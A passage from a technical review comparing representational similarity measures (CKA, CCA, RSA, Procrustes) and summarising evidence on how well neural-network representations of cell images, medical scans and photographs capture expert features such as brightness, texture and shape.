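When $Y$ contains both descriptors, each with variance 1, the two tables contain the same information, but CKA is only 0.77 because the representation gives brightness a larger variance than length. Recording length in a unit a hundred times smaller raises its variance to 10,000 and lowers CKA to 0.10, even though the images and the network are unchanged.

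CKA stays the same if we rotate a table or multiply all of its columns by the same number. Researchers can give every descriptor variance 1 before computing the score so that the choice of units doesn't affect it. Near-duplicate descriptors can still skew the score. For example, when compared with a table that has ten copies of brightness and one column for length, all with variance 1, a representation that contains both properties equally scores 0.77, but one that contains only brightness scores 0.995.

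Real toolkits have the same imbalance. PyRadiomics has only 16 shape features, so shape makes up about 1% of the total variance in a standardised feature table. Removing duplicate features helps, as does computing CKA separately for shape, brightness and texture.

### Representational similarity analysis

RSA also compares relationships between images, but usually starts from distances. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of images in the representation, does the same with the descriptors, and correlates the two lists. With $N$ images, each list has $N(N-1)/2$ entries, or about 50 million for 10,000 images. The entries aren't independent, because each image contributes to $N-1$ of them. A permutation test should therefore shuffle the images rather than the pairs.

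*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes RSA and linear CKA as closely related because both compare image-by-image tables. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) notes that RSA becomes equivalent to CKA if we add a centring step. In the two-component example, correlating squared Euclidean distances over many images also gives 0.995 and 0.10 if brightness and length are independent and normally distributed.

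RSA leaves more choices to the researcher than CKA does. With Euclidean distances, the score doesn't change if a whole table is rotated or multiplied by one number, but it depends on the units of individual descriptors. A popular alternative defines the distance between two images as 1 minus the Pearson correlation between their rows. For a row of descriptors, calculating this correlation involves averaging brightness, area and roundness together, which makes little sense unless the researcher has standardised them. The result also depends on the axes, because rotating a representation changes the average across its units.

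The researcher must also choose between Pearson and Spearman correlation to compare the two lists of distances.

### Procrustes distance

The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart two tables remain after we rotate or reflect one to match the other as closely as possible. If the tables have different numbers of columns, we first add columns of zeros to the narrower one. The squared distance is

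$$d^2 = \min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert Y-XR\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*,$$

where $R$ is the rotation or reflection and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a table's singular values. Researchers usually first scale each table so that its squared entries add up to 1. The squared distance then lies between 0 and 2, and $1-d^2/2$ is a similarity between 0 and 1.

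For a descriptor that lies exactly on component $k$, this similarity is $\sqrt{\lambda_k/\sum_i\lambda_i}$. Brightness scores 0.95 and length scores 0.30. The gap is smaller than with CKA because the Procrustes distance depends on standard deviations, while CKA depends on variances, which give the largest components more weight.

| Measure | Does rotating a table change the score? | Does rescaling one column change it? | Brightness (variance 10) | Length (variance 1) |
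|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | No | No | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | No | Yes | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean distances | No | Yes | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| Procrustes similarity | No | Yes | 0.95 | 0.30 |

SVCCA can give a more extreme result than any of these. If the researcher keeps only enough components to cover 90% of the variance, brightness alone meets that threshold, so length is dropped and scores 0.

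### What the scores imply for probes

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed how CCA and CKA relate to linear probes. They consider giving every image a random target value, fitting one linear readout from $X$ and another from $Y$, and measuring how similar the two readouts' outputs are. This similarity, averaged over random targets and suitably normalised, equals linear CKA if the fit penalises only large weights. If the fit penalises only large outputs, it equals the mean squared CCA correlation, provided $X$ and $Y$ have the same number of columns. Ridge regression penalises both and falls between the two.

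Harvey and colleagues proved that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average, but the converse doesn't always hold. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) similarly shows that ridge regression must predict well when linear CKA is close to 1, but can also predict well when CKA is low.

These measures are therefore better evidence for agreement than against it. Averages over random targets can also hide a failure on the few descriptors an expert cares about.

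### Too few images

All of these scores can be high by chance. CCA is the most vulnerable because, like a probe without a penalty, it can fit almost anything when there are more units than images. With 1,000 images and 2,048 units, every canonical correlation is almost always 1, even if the descriptors are random numbers.

Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to every representation with as many independent dimensions as there are images. Adding a penalty to CCA, or testing its weights on held-out images, avoids this guaranteed perfect score.

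The problem begins well before that point. For two tables of unrelated, normally distributed noise, the expected score follows the same rule as a probe's $R^2$ on the images used to fit it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R^2_{\text{CCA}}\right]=\frac{D}{N-1},$$

where $D$ is the width of the wider table and is at most $N-1$. With 512 units and 1,000 images, the expected score is already 0.51. Large microscopy datasets are much safer. In the largest dataset of Treis and colleagues, with over 100,000 wells, unrelated tables would score only about 0.014.

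CKA is less affected, but a similar calculation gives a score of about 0.18 for noise with equal variance in every column, with 2,048 units, 50 descriptors and 1,000 images. Comparing two wide networks is riskier, because pure noise scores about 0.89 when both have eight times as many units as images.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this with a permutation test. They take a high percentile of the shuffled scores, usually the 95th, as a threshold $\tau$ and rescale the real score $s$ to

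$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If the raw score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.20. When researchers report the best-matching layer, they must repeat the search over layers for every shuffle, because deeper networks have more layers that could match well by chance.

The correction weakened a prominent earlier result, that image and language networks become more alike as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of networks on 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it.

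A nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. It is the fraction of an image's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both tables, and its expected score by chance is only $k/(N-1)$, regardless of the number of units.

Having too few units causes the opposite error. Kang and colleagues found that CCA and CKA underestimate similarity when researchers observe only a small sample of a system's units. This mainly affects brain recordings, but it can also happen when someone analyses a random subset of a network's units to save computation.

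### Testing the measures

In an early test, published in 2019, Kornblith and colleagues checked whether similarity measures could match up the layers of two networks. They trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design but different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For each layer in one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was at the same depth, which would happen roughly 10% of the time by chance. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, SVCCA at most 15.1%, PWCCA 11.1% and ordinary CCA at most 10.6%.

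This result helped make CKA popular, but it depended on the type of network. When the researchers repeated the test on language transformers, all the measures performed clearly better than chance, and mean squared CCA was among the best.

Layer-matching tests favor measures that are unaffected by differences between networks trained from different random seeds. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) also tested whether measures respond when a representation loses useful information. They deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest, and used a probe to measure how well the remaining components predicted whether film reviews were positive. They then checked how many components they had to delete before each measure showed a larger change than it usually shows between two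 seeds.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change exceeded seed differences | Probe accuracy at that point (originally 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so CKA missed most of the loss. This is the same problem as in the variance example, now in a real network, and it matters here because expert-defined features may well lie in low-variance components. PWCCA detected such losses better but was too sensitive to the random seed. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer within the same model.

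Ding and colleagues then measured how well each score tracked differences in probe accuracy. When they varied depth and seed, the rank correlations for the film-review task were 0.91 for CKA, 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for PWCCA. When they deleted components, the correlations were 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA, so Procrustes was close to the best in both cases. But for image networks tested on corrupted photographs, neither Procrustes nor CKA exceeded 0.06, so having similar representations was a poor predictor of having similar robustness.

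Later tests included more measures and more networks. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 image networks from six families, such as convolutional networks trained with labels and transformers trained without them, to see whether pairs from the same family received higher similarity scores than pairs from different families. Its statistic, $d'$, is the difference between the two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

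An extended version, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), reports $d'$ values of 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for CKA, 2.96 for Procrustes, 2.09 for linear regression, 1.55 for PWCCA and 1.02 for SVCCA. The more a measure could reshape one representation to fit another, the less it separated the families.

That doesn't make RSA the most accurate measure, because two families may arrange images differently while making the same properties readable. A measure of readable information should then give them similar scores. The difference matters only if we want to compare the arrangements themselves.

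*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on six tests and found no overall winner. Two of the tests are particularly relevant to visual features. In one, the researchers trained groups of image networks on pictures with artificial shortcuts, which revealed the correct label more reliably for some groups than for others. For ResNet18, a convolutional network, CKA, RSA and Procrustes separated the groups perfectly (a score of 1.00), while SVCCA scored 0.55. In the other test, the groups differed in how heavily the researchers augmented the training data. RSA scored 0.98, CKA and PWCCA 0.90, Procrustes 0.71 and SVCCA 0.40. Across all the tests on image networks, the best measure was one that compares nearest neighbours.

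In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) compared 27 representations of speech with an expert-defined reference rather than with each other. The reference was the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which distinguish vowels. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the representations almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.94. When Khaous and Wisniewski removed untrained networks and other controls, the correlations for the remaining 16 ranged from 0.78 to 0.91.

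Pre-trained networks matched the reference better than simple, non-learned sound features by about 0.05, but this gap varied by more than that depending on the vowels chosen. It differed by 0.146 on average between random sets of five English vowels. The equivalent choice in microscopy is which treatments to include and how to group the cells, so researchers should report it and test alternatives. The study tested sound, so the size of the effect may differ for images.

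### Choosing a measure

Fitting a probe for each descriptor and reporting all the held-out scores is the best way to find out which expert-defined features are readable. A single score for the whole table can't show which descriptors agree with the network's representation. Klabunde and colleagues point out that treating rotated tables as equivalent makes no sense when the axes have fixed meanings, as descriptors do. For example, CKA would give the same score if we replaced area and brightness with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$.

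CCA is useful for estimating how many independent dimensions two tables share, as long as there are many more images than columns. The sum of the squared canonical correlations gives a rough count. CKA and RSA instead test whether the images that differ most in the representation also differ most in the experts' measurements. Procrustes is a reasonable choice when smaller components should also have some influence. Its unsquared distance $d$ also obeys the triangle inequality, which helps researchers group many training variants by similarity.

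We can run linear regression in both directions to see which table contains more. In the two-component example, the representation explains 100% of the variance in length, but length explains only $1/11$, or 9%, of the variance in the representation. The representation therefore contains the descriptor and much else, which a single symmetric score such as a CKA of 0.10 can't show.

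## Which expert features appear in representations of cells and medical scans?

In images of cells, linear probes recover brightness and texture much better than shape. The evidence for medical scans is weaker, because most studies correlate single units with single descriptors in fewer than 250 patients.

### Brightness and texture before shape

The most detailed evidence comes from the Cell Painting experiments of Treis and colleagues, who fitted probes to three networks on three datasets. DINOv3 had learned from ordinary photographs, OpenPhenom from microscope images of cells, and SubCell from the Human Protein Atlas, a collection of images that show where proteins occur in cells. The researchers then trained all three further to match each cell's image with a numerical description of the treatment the cell had received. Because the probes tested networks tuned to tell treatments apart,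 general-purpose networks might give different results.

The JUMP-CP dataset contains bone cancer cells exposed to 1,466 chemical compounds. RxRx1 contains liver cancer cells exposed to 1,108 treatments that suppress genes, and RxRx3-core contains blood vessel cells in which one of 735 genes was knocked out.

The probes used 50 numbers per well to predict about 1,400 CellProfiler descriptors for a held-out batch of wells. The table gives the range of median correlations within each group of descriptors.

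| Group of descriptors | Median correlation, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Brightness and texture | 0.28 to 0.68 |
| Granularity (the sizes of bright structures) and radial distribution (how a stain spreads from centre to edge) | 0.15 to 0.51 |
| Size and shape, including Zernike moments | 0.02 to 0.34 |

On RxRx1 and JUMP-CP, the lowest median correlation for brightness and texture was 0.40, which is above the highest median for shape on any dataset. Even a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of a descriptor's variance unexplained. A correlation of 0.34 explains 12% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.02 explains almost none.

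The ranking was the same for all 36 combinations of three networks, three datasets and four ways of preparing the images. Each combination was trained only once, but 36 separate runs are unlikely to produce the same order by accident. The processing applied after training is a more serious concern, because it was the same for all 36 and could have weakened shape in every case.

Treis and colleagues didn't test untrained networks. Overall brightness can probably be read from those networks too, so some of the advantage of brightness over shape may have existed before training.

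### The cell and its surroundings

A representation can match the descriptors poorly because it encodes neighbouring cells or the background, which the descriptors don't measure. Treis and colleagues trained each network both on ordinary crops and on crops showing only the cell against a black background. To show how much the surroundings mattered, the table gives the median correlation over all descriptors, first for the ordinary crops and then for the cell alone.

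| Dataset | DINOv3 | OpenPhenom | SubCell |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUMP-CP | 0.278 → 0.332 | 0.293 → 0.335 | 0.290 → 0.332 |
| RxRx3-core | 0.217 → 0.283 | 0.311 → 0.432 | 0.183 → 0.233 |
| RxRx1 | 0.487 → 0.409 | 0.526 → 0.474 | 0.464 → 0.485 |

Removing the surroundings improved the predictions for every network on JUMP-CP and RxRx3-core. On RxRx1, it improved them for one network and worsened them for two, but most of these changes were around 0.05, which is small for a comparison of single training runs.

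Shape features remained the hardest group to predict even when the background was black. This is surprising because blackening the background makes the cell's outline a sharp edge.

The other two ways of preparing the images added four small squares in the corners, whose brightness indicated the number of cells in the microscope's field of view. With the background removed, these squares raised DINOv3's median on RxRx1 from 0.409 to 0.521, although the descriptors measure only the cell itself. The squares probably helped because crowding changes how cells look, so the number of neighbours helps predict a cell's size and staining. A probe can therefore succeed partly by using information about how crowded the well is. On JUMP-CP, the squares made the predictions slightly worse.

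Gopalakrishnan, Ma and Xie (2024), in *Grad-CAMO*, looked more directly at which parts of the image influence a network. They grew liver cancer cells in three dimensions, treated them with the drug stavudine at five doses or left them untreated, and imaged 52,311 cells. They trained a convolutional network to predict the dose from a block of image centred on one cell. It was correct for 85% of the test cells, which came from wells not used in training.

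To locate the evidence behind each prediction, they used Grad-CAM. This method takes the maps from a late layer, weights each one by how strongly the network's score for its predicted dose responds to it, adds them up and keeps the positive values. The result is a heat map $G$. Their own score is the share of the heat that falls on the central cell,

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_v G_v M_v}{\sum_v G_v},$$

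where $v$ runs over the points of the block and $M_v$ is 1 inside the cell's mask and 0 outside it.

The average score was only 0.26, and just 30% of cells scored above 0.25. In some cases the heatmap highlighted the central cell, as intended, but in others it highlighted a neighbouring cell or background noise. The representations also clustered by where in the well the microscope took the image, even after a correction for technical differences.

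These scores would be easier to judge next to the score of an uninformative heat map. If a cell fills 20% of its block, heat spread evenly over the block would score 0.20, so an average of 0.26 would be barely better. Grad-CAM maps are also coarse, because the late layer has far fewer positions than the image, so some heat may spill over the edge of a cell that the network responded to. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested one network on one drug and didn't compare its representation with descriptors. Their result offers a plausible reason why black backgrounds helped in two of the three datasets of Treis and colleagues, since blacking out the background removes neighbouring cells that could otherwise affect the representation.

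### Could the processing have hidden shape?

Treis and colleagues probed averages of the cells in each well rather than representations of single cells. They scaled each cell's list of numbers to length 1, averaged the lists within each well, rescaled the averages using untreated wells, and compressed the results to 50 principal components. There are reasons to think these steps might affect information about shape more than information about brightness, but the researchers don't test this.

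Averaging over cells preserves the average of any descriptor that is a weighted sum of units. If the sum gives the right area for every cell, the same sum applied to the averages gives the right average area. Averaging can lose this information when the relationship is not linear. For example, a unit might be positive for cells stretched horizontally, negative for cells stretched vertically, and zero for round cells. In a well full of long cells pointing in random directions, the positive and negative values cancel, and the unit's average is the same as in a well of round cells. The two wells have quite different average elongation, but a linear probe on the averages could not recover it from this unit. Brightness has no direction, so it does not cancel in this way.

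Treis and colleagues randomly rotated and flipped the training images, which helps train a network to give the same output for every orientation and makes complete cancellation less likely. Scaling each list to length 1 could also lose information, because it discards anything encoded in the overall size of the network's values.

Reducing the 128 numbers to 50 removes the directions in which wells vary least. The researchers had first rescaled the data so that untreated wells varied about equally in every direction, so the remaining components are mainly those that the treatments change. If the treatments changed staining more than shape, the reduction would be more likely to discard shape, even if the network had represented it well.

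Before applying any network, the researchers removed cells whose nuclear area, cytoplasmic area or ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm fell in the top or bottom 2.5%. Removing these tails from a normally distributed measurement cuts its variance by about 24%, and a descriptor that varies less is harder to predict. The filtering could lower the scores for size, but it does not explain the low scores of Zernike moments well, because they describe form independently of size.

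The direct test would be to fit probes to individual cells, using all 128 numbers, and see whether the gap between texture and shape shrinks. A flexible probe could also detect nonlinearly encoded shape information, which Treis and colleagues couldn't rule out. They don't identify the cause of the pattern, but name the networks' architecture, pretraining images and training objective as candidates.

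### Macrophages and canonical correlations

A study with different cells, stains and software provides similar evidence. In *Multi-omics Prediction from High-content Cellular Imaging with Deep Learning*, Mehrizi, Mehrjou and colleagues (2023) knocked out about 150 genes in macrophages, a type of immune cell. They stained the nucleus, the mitochondria (which supply the cell's energy) and actin, a protein that supports the cell's structure. Their network, a modified ResNet18, learned to place wells with the same gene knocked out close together and other wells further apart. Its representation had 128 units, averaged over many cells in a well.

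The researchers mainly wanted to predict the amounts of RNA and protein in the cells. To interpret the representation, they also used CCA to compare it with descriptors from Harmony, a commercial program for analysing microscope images. Agreement was highest for the cytoplasm's "profile" features and for descriptors of the mitochondrial stain, including filters that pick out bright spots, dark spots, ridges and valleys. It was lowest for the symmetry and compactness of the cell and cytoplasm, and for the numbers of round and elongated cells in a well.

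This resembles the pattern in Cell Painting, with texture near the top and shape near the bottom. The match is only rough because Mehrizi and colleagues present the agreement as a heat map without coefficients, so we can't tell how large the gap is. They also don't define symmetry and compactness, which could refer to the cell's outline or to the arrangement of stain inside it. The counts of round and elongated cells are clearer evidence about shape, but a linear method may miss them simply because they depend on a cut-off between "round" and "not round".

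The researchers also made heat maps of the pixels that most affected the network's predictions, and judged by eye that the network focused on the general shape of the cell, especially the nucleus. This need not contradict the CCA result, because a heat map shows where the influential pixels are but not which of their properties matters. For example, a network that measured only the brightness of the nucleus would still produce a heat map in the shape of a nucleus.

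### Tumours on CT, PET and ultrasound

Studies of medical scans usually have far fewer images and test far more pairs of expert features and network units. *Improving Prognostic Performance in Resectable Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* (Zhang, Lobo-Mueller and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,428 radiomic features with units from two networks, using CT scans of 68 patients with pancreatic cancer. It used 2,048 units from an intermediate layer of a network trained on ordinary photographs, and 64 units from the last layer before the classifier in a network trained on lung CT scans. Matching every feature with every unit gives about three million pairs.

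The average absolute correlation with the radiomic features was 0.15 for the photograph network's features and 0.16 for the lung network's. The radiomic features correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.27 on average. With 68 patients, unrelated normally distributed variables would give an average of about 0.10, so 0.15 is only slightly above chance.

The strongest correlation, 0.93, was between one unit of the lung network and cluster prominence, a texture measure computed from the co-occurrence matrix after applying an edge-highlighting filter. If the variables were unrelated and normally distributed, the highest correlation among this network's 91,392 pairs would typically be about 0.5, so chance alone is a poor explanation for 0.93. A few unusual patients could be a better explanation, because cluster prominence raises differences in grey level to the fourth power, which can give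 some tumours extremely high values. A rank correlation or a scatter plot would show whether the relationship held across all 68 patients.

The averages by type of feature don't show a general disadvantage for shape. The table covers features computed on the unfiltered scan.

| Radiomic features | Photograph network | Lung CT network |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Co-occurrence texture | 0.16 | 0.21 |
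| Shape | 0.18 | 0.06 |

In the lung network, shape scored far below brightness and texture, as in the cell studies, and no better than chance. In the photograph network, shape scored slightly higher than the other two. Zhang and colleagues took the units from different depths of networks trained on different images, so we can't say which of these differences caused the results to differ.

In *DRTOP*, Afshar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2020) studied 132 patients with lung cancer who had both a CT scan, which shows anatomy, and a PET scan, which shows where tissue takes up a radioactive sugar. They trained a small convolutional network on each type of scan to predict outcomes such as survival. They then correlated the 32 units in each network's second-to-last layer with hand-crafted features from the same type of scan. They used 42 of these features in all, so they tested roughly 1,300 pairs.

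The researchers describe the PET units as highly correlated with the PET features and the CT correlations as weaker. They show the values only as colours, so we can't compare them with the pancreatic study or with a chance level. The way they prepared the images may have contributed to the agreement. They placed each tumour on a black square of fixed size without rescaling it, so a larger tumour covered more of the square. Any unit that added up brightness would correlate with tumour size and with every descriptor that grows with size.

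In the breast ultrasound study of Prinzi and colleagues, the matched units may have followed energy and related measures because they respond to the total amount of bright tissue, which depends on both size and brightness. Lesion size alone fits the results less well. The 474 radiomic features included two-dimensional shape features, which in PyRadiomics include area and perimeter, but none of these reached even the lowest threshold of 0.30.

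The number of matches expected by chance depends on how many units and lesions were compared. ResNet50 normally ends in 2,048 units, which would give about 970,000 unit-feature pairs. Roughly 19,000 of those would pass a correlation of 0.30 by chance with only the 47 test lesions, but fewer than two would with all 237. The researchers found at most a few hundred matches, so they probably used more than the test lesions or a much narrower layer. If they used more lesions, most of the matches are likely to be real.

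### Equal predictions from different content

Some researchers compare descriptors and representations by testing how well each predicts a third quantity. Ndubuisi (2026) did this in *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?*, using microscope slides of breast cancer tissue from 284 patients. The targets were four scores that summarise the activity of groups of genes, measured from the tumour's RNA. Each score reflects a property of the tumour, such as how fast its cells divide or how many immune cells it contains.

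One set of predictions came from UNI2, which gives 1,536 numbers per image. UNI2 is a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images for use in many tasks. Another set came from 54 features based on counts of different cell types, and a third came from tissue composition, meaning the proportions of the slide that are carcinoma, supporting tissue and so on. All the predictions were for patients left out of the fitting. The table gives their rank correlations with the measured scores.

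| Gene activity score | Tissue composition | 54 cell-count features | UNI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone-related (ER/luminal) | 0.207 | 0.438 | 0.487 |
| Cell division | 0.229 | 0.427 | 0.513 |
| Basal (typical of an aggressive subtype) | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.493 |
| Immune | 0.082 | 0.518 | 0.561 |

UNI2 did best on every score, but cell counts came within 0.043 to 0.085 of it. For the basal score, the difference of 0.024 between UNI2 and composition alone was not statistically significant. The choice of network also matters. An earlier version of the analysis used a different foundation model, CONCH, for the immune score, and cell counts did better than CONCH (0.518 to 0.470).

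Two methods can make equally accurate predictions from different features, so the accuracy scores don't show that UNI2 mostly counts cells. Suppose that a gene score depends equally on the number of immune cells and the texture of the nuclei, and that these two properties are unrelated. A method that measures only the number of immune cells will then predict the score as well as one that measures only texture, even though they use unrelated information.

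We can work out how much room the numbers leave. If two predictions have correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the same target, their correlation with each other must lie between

$$r_1r_2-\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad r_1r_2+\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

For the immune score, where the correlations are 0.518 and 0.561, the correlation between the two predictions could be anywhere from −0.42 to almost 1. They could be nearly identical, unrelated or negatively correlated.

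Combining the two sources is a better test. Ndubuisi added tissue composition to UNI2's representation, and no score rose by more than 0.004. He concludes that the representation already contains the compositional information. The result shows that composition adds little to predictions of these four scores, but the representation could still lack aspects of composition that are irrelevant to them. Fitting a probe to predict each cell count or tissue proportion from the representation would test his conclusion directly.

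Combining radiomic and network features gave mixed results in the cancer scans. Zhang and colleagues trained one classifier on radiomic features and one on each network's units, then a final classifier on the three outputs. When predicting survival in 30 patients from another hospital, this raised the area under the ROC curve, a standard score for classifiers, by 16% over network features alone. This suggests that the radiomic features contained information that the units lacked or expressed in a less usable form. Afshar and colleagues saw no improvement in their lung cancer patients, but they tested on only 20% of their small dataset. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Rad-VLSM*, also assume that the two kinds of feature complement each other, and their breast ultrasound system feeds selected radiomic features and a network's own features into the same diagnosis step.

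A network can also do its task well while agreeing poorly with the experts' features. On RxRx3-core with black backgrounds, Treis and colleagues scored how well each network grouped wells whose cells lacked the same gene, on a scale from 0 to 1. The networks' ranking on this score was exactly the reverse of their ranking on predicting descriptors.

| Network | Grouping wells by treatment | Median correlation with descriptors |
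|---|---|---|
| SubCell | 0.716 | 0.233 |
| DINOv3 | 0.469 | 0.283 |
| OpenPhenom | 0.136 | 0.432 |

The CellProfiler descriptors scored only 0.011 at grouping wells on this dataset, although unlike the networks, they were not trained on the treatments. SubCell must therefore have relied on differences that the descriptors miss or capture poorly. Three networks are too few to establish a general trade-off, and their median correlations were almost the same on JUMP-CP.

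Similarly, in the ultrasound study, the vision transformer classified 83% of the test lesions from the first hospital correctly, compared with 72% for ResNet50, even though none of the transformer's units matched a radiomic feature. At a second hospital, ResNet50 did better, with 73% compared with 63% for the transformer. The test sets were small, and comparing two networks isn't enough to show whether networks that match radiomic features generalise better.

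### Why the numbers don't share a scale

A correlation of 0.4 in one of these studies doesn't mean the same as 0.4 in another.

| Study | Images | Representation and descriptors | Measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treis and colleagues | 12,581 to 104,166 wells per dataset | 50 components; about 1,400 descriptors | Linear probe, tested on a new batch |
| Mehrizi and colleagues | Eight plates of 384 wells | 128 units; Harmony software's descriptors | CCA |
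| Zhang and colleagues | CT scans of 68 patients | 2,048 and 64 units; 1,428 descriptors | Pearson correlation of each pair |
| Afshar and colleagues | CT and PET scans of 132 patients | 32 units per type of scan; 42 descriptors | Correlation of each pair |
| Prinzi and colleagues | Ultrasound images of 237 lesions | ResNet50 and transformer units; 474 descriptors | Spearman correlation of each pair, above a threshold |

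The largest obstacle is the difference between probes and comparisons of single units with single descriptors. A probe can recover a descriptor that no single unit follows closely, so the average of 0.15 in the pancreatic study puts almost no limit on how much information a probe could recover. Fitting probes to those scans would be difficult because 68 patients are too few to reliably estimate weights for 2,048 units. Researchers could instead apply the same network to a larger collection of CT scans, since computing the descriptors requires an outlined tumour but not the patient's outcome.

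Most of the networks had been trained or tuned for a specific task. In the cell studies, they learned to separate treatments, and in the lung and ultrasound studies, they learned to predict recurrence, survival or malignancy. A feature that doesn't help with the task in one dataset may help in another, so its absence from a network's representation may reflect the choice of task as much as any general tendency of networks.

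Image preparation also matters, particularly for size. Treis and colleagues cropped every cell at the same scale, so larger cells appeared larger. Prinzi and colleagues shrank the big lesions to a common size, which removed the size differences among them from the network's input. The radiomic features still recorded those differences because the software measured the original images. A weak correlation with area could therefore result from the resizing rather than from the network.

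CellProfiler's "shape" group also mixes area with measures of form such as roundness, and PyRadiomics does the same for tumours. Treis and colleagues report one median for the whole group, which would be low even if a probe recovered area well but failed on everything else. Biologists often care about the difference between size and form, because a drug that enlarges nuclei may act differently from one that distorts them. Separate held-out scores for area, elongation and roundness would show whether the networks miss size, form or both.

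## Which expert features appear in representations of ordinary photographs?

Networks trained on everyday photographs represent colour, texture and shape, and the evidence for shape is stronger than it is in cell images. The results for photographs and cells are hard to compare directly because the methods differ. Treis and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each descriptor of a cell, whereas most researchers working with photographs vary one property and measure how much the representation changes, or ask people to name what the representation distinguishes.

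### Rendering one change at a time

In 2015, Aubry and Russell measured how strongly networks represent colour, shape and viewpoint, using rendered images in which properties vary independently. They rendered the images from 3D models of 1,261 chairs, 701 sofas, 485 cars, 258 beds and 191 toilets.

They rendered each 3D model in a category with every value of a second property, such as 125 colours or 36 viewing angles, and computed what share of a layer's variance each property explained.

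If a unit's value is 1 for a red armchair, 3 for a blue armchair, 5 for a red stool and 7 for a blue stool, the variance of these four values is 5. The averages for red and blue are 3 and 5, which have a variance of 1, so colour explains 20%. The averages for the armchair and the stool are 2 and 6, which have a variance of 4, so the type of chair explains 80%. No variance is left over because changing red to blue raises the unit's value by 2 for both types. If the colour change affected the value only for the armchair, some of the variance would depend on the combination of colour and type. For a whole layer, the same calculation uses variances summed over all units.

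Aubry and Russell tested three convolutional networks. AlexNet and a version of VGG were trained to classify objects in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The third, Places, had the same architecture as AlexNet but was trained on pictures of scenes. The table shows AlexNet's results for the output of its last convolutional stage and for the next two layers.

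| Pictures | Property | Last convolutional stage | Next layer | Layer after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black rectangles | Position | 49.8% | 45.1% | 33.9% |
| | Aspect ratio | 9.5% | 22.3% | 37.0% |
| Objects from different viewpoints | Viewpoint (angle, position or size) | 26.4% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| | Which model | 28.2% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
| Objects in different colours | Object colour | 23.2% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
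| | Which model | 56.6% | 52.1% | 52.5% |

The rectangle's aspect ratio, a simple shape descriptor, explained almost four times as much variance in the last of these layers as in the first. In the colour experiment, each object had a single uniform colour, so the models differed mainly in three-dimensional shape. Shape therefore explained about twice as much variance as colour.

These shares depend on the range of values each property takes. Adding more shades between red and blue would barely change the result, but restricting the colours to pale greys would make colour seem less important. A probe could still succeed on a property with a small share.

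Which of two properties explains more of the variance in a representation can depend on the images. When Aubry and Russell placed a coloured square on a coloured background, background colour explained 39.9% of the variance in the last AlexNet layer they tested, and the square's colour explained 19.2%. With three-dimensional objects, background colour explained 14.4% and object colour 24.0%.

Colour mattered more in the Places network. In the last tested layer, it explained 34.9% of the variance when the object's colour changed and 35.1% when the background's colour changed. Aubry and Russell suggest that colour is a better clue to the type of scene than to the type of object. The networks share an architecture, so the difference plausibly comes from their training task and images, although the researchers tested only one trained copy of each network.

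They also showed the networks 1,331 images, each filled with one colour. The first two principal components of AlexNet and Places arranged the colours roughly in a hue wheel, while VGG's first component resembled saturation. All three networks needed about 20 components to cover 95% of the variance, even though three numbers define each colour. Their representations of colour were therefore strongly nonlinear functions of the red, green and blue values.

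To check the viewpoint results on real photographs, Aubry and Russell matched 1,000 pictures of chairs to their most similar renderings. The rendering's viewing angle was correct to within 20° for 60% of the photographs using AlexNet's last convolutional stage, 39% using the next layer and 26% using the one after that. This fits the decline in the table.

### Estimating the number of shape and texture units

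Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many of a network's units encode each property. They took photographs containing a single object and used style transfer, a method that repaints an image in the style of another, to give each photograph five different textures. They then formed two kinds of pairs:

- For shape, they paired two versions of the same photograph with different textures.
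- For texture, they paired photographs of different kinds of object with the same texture.

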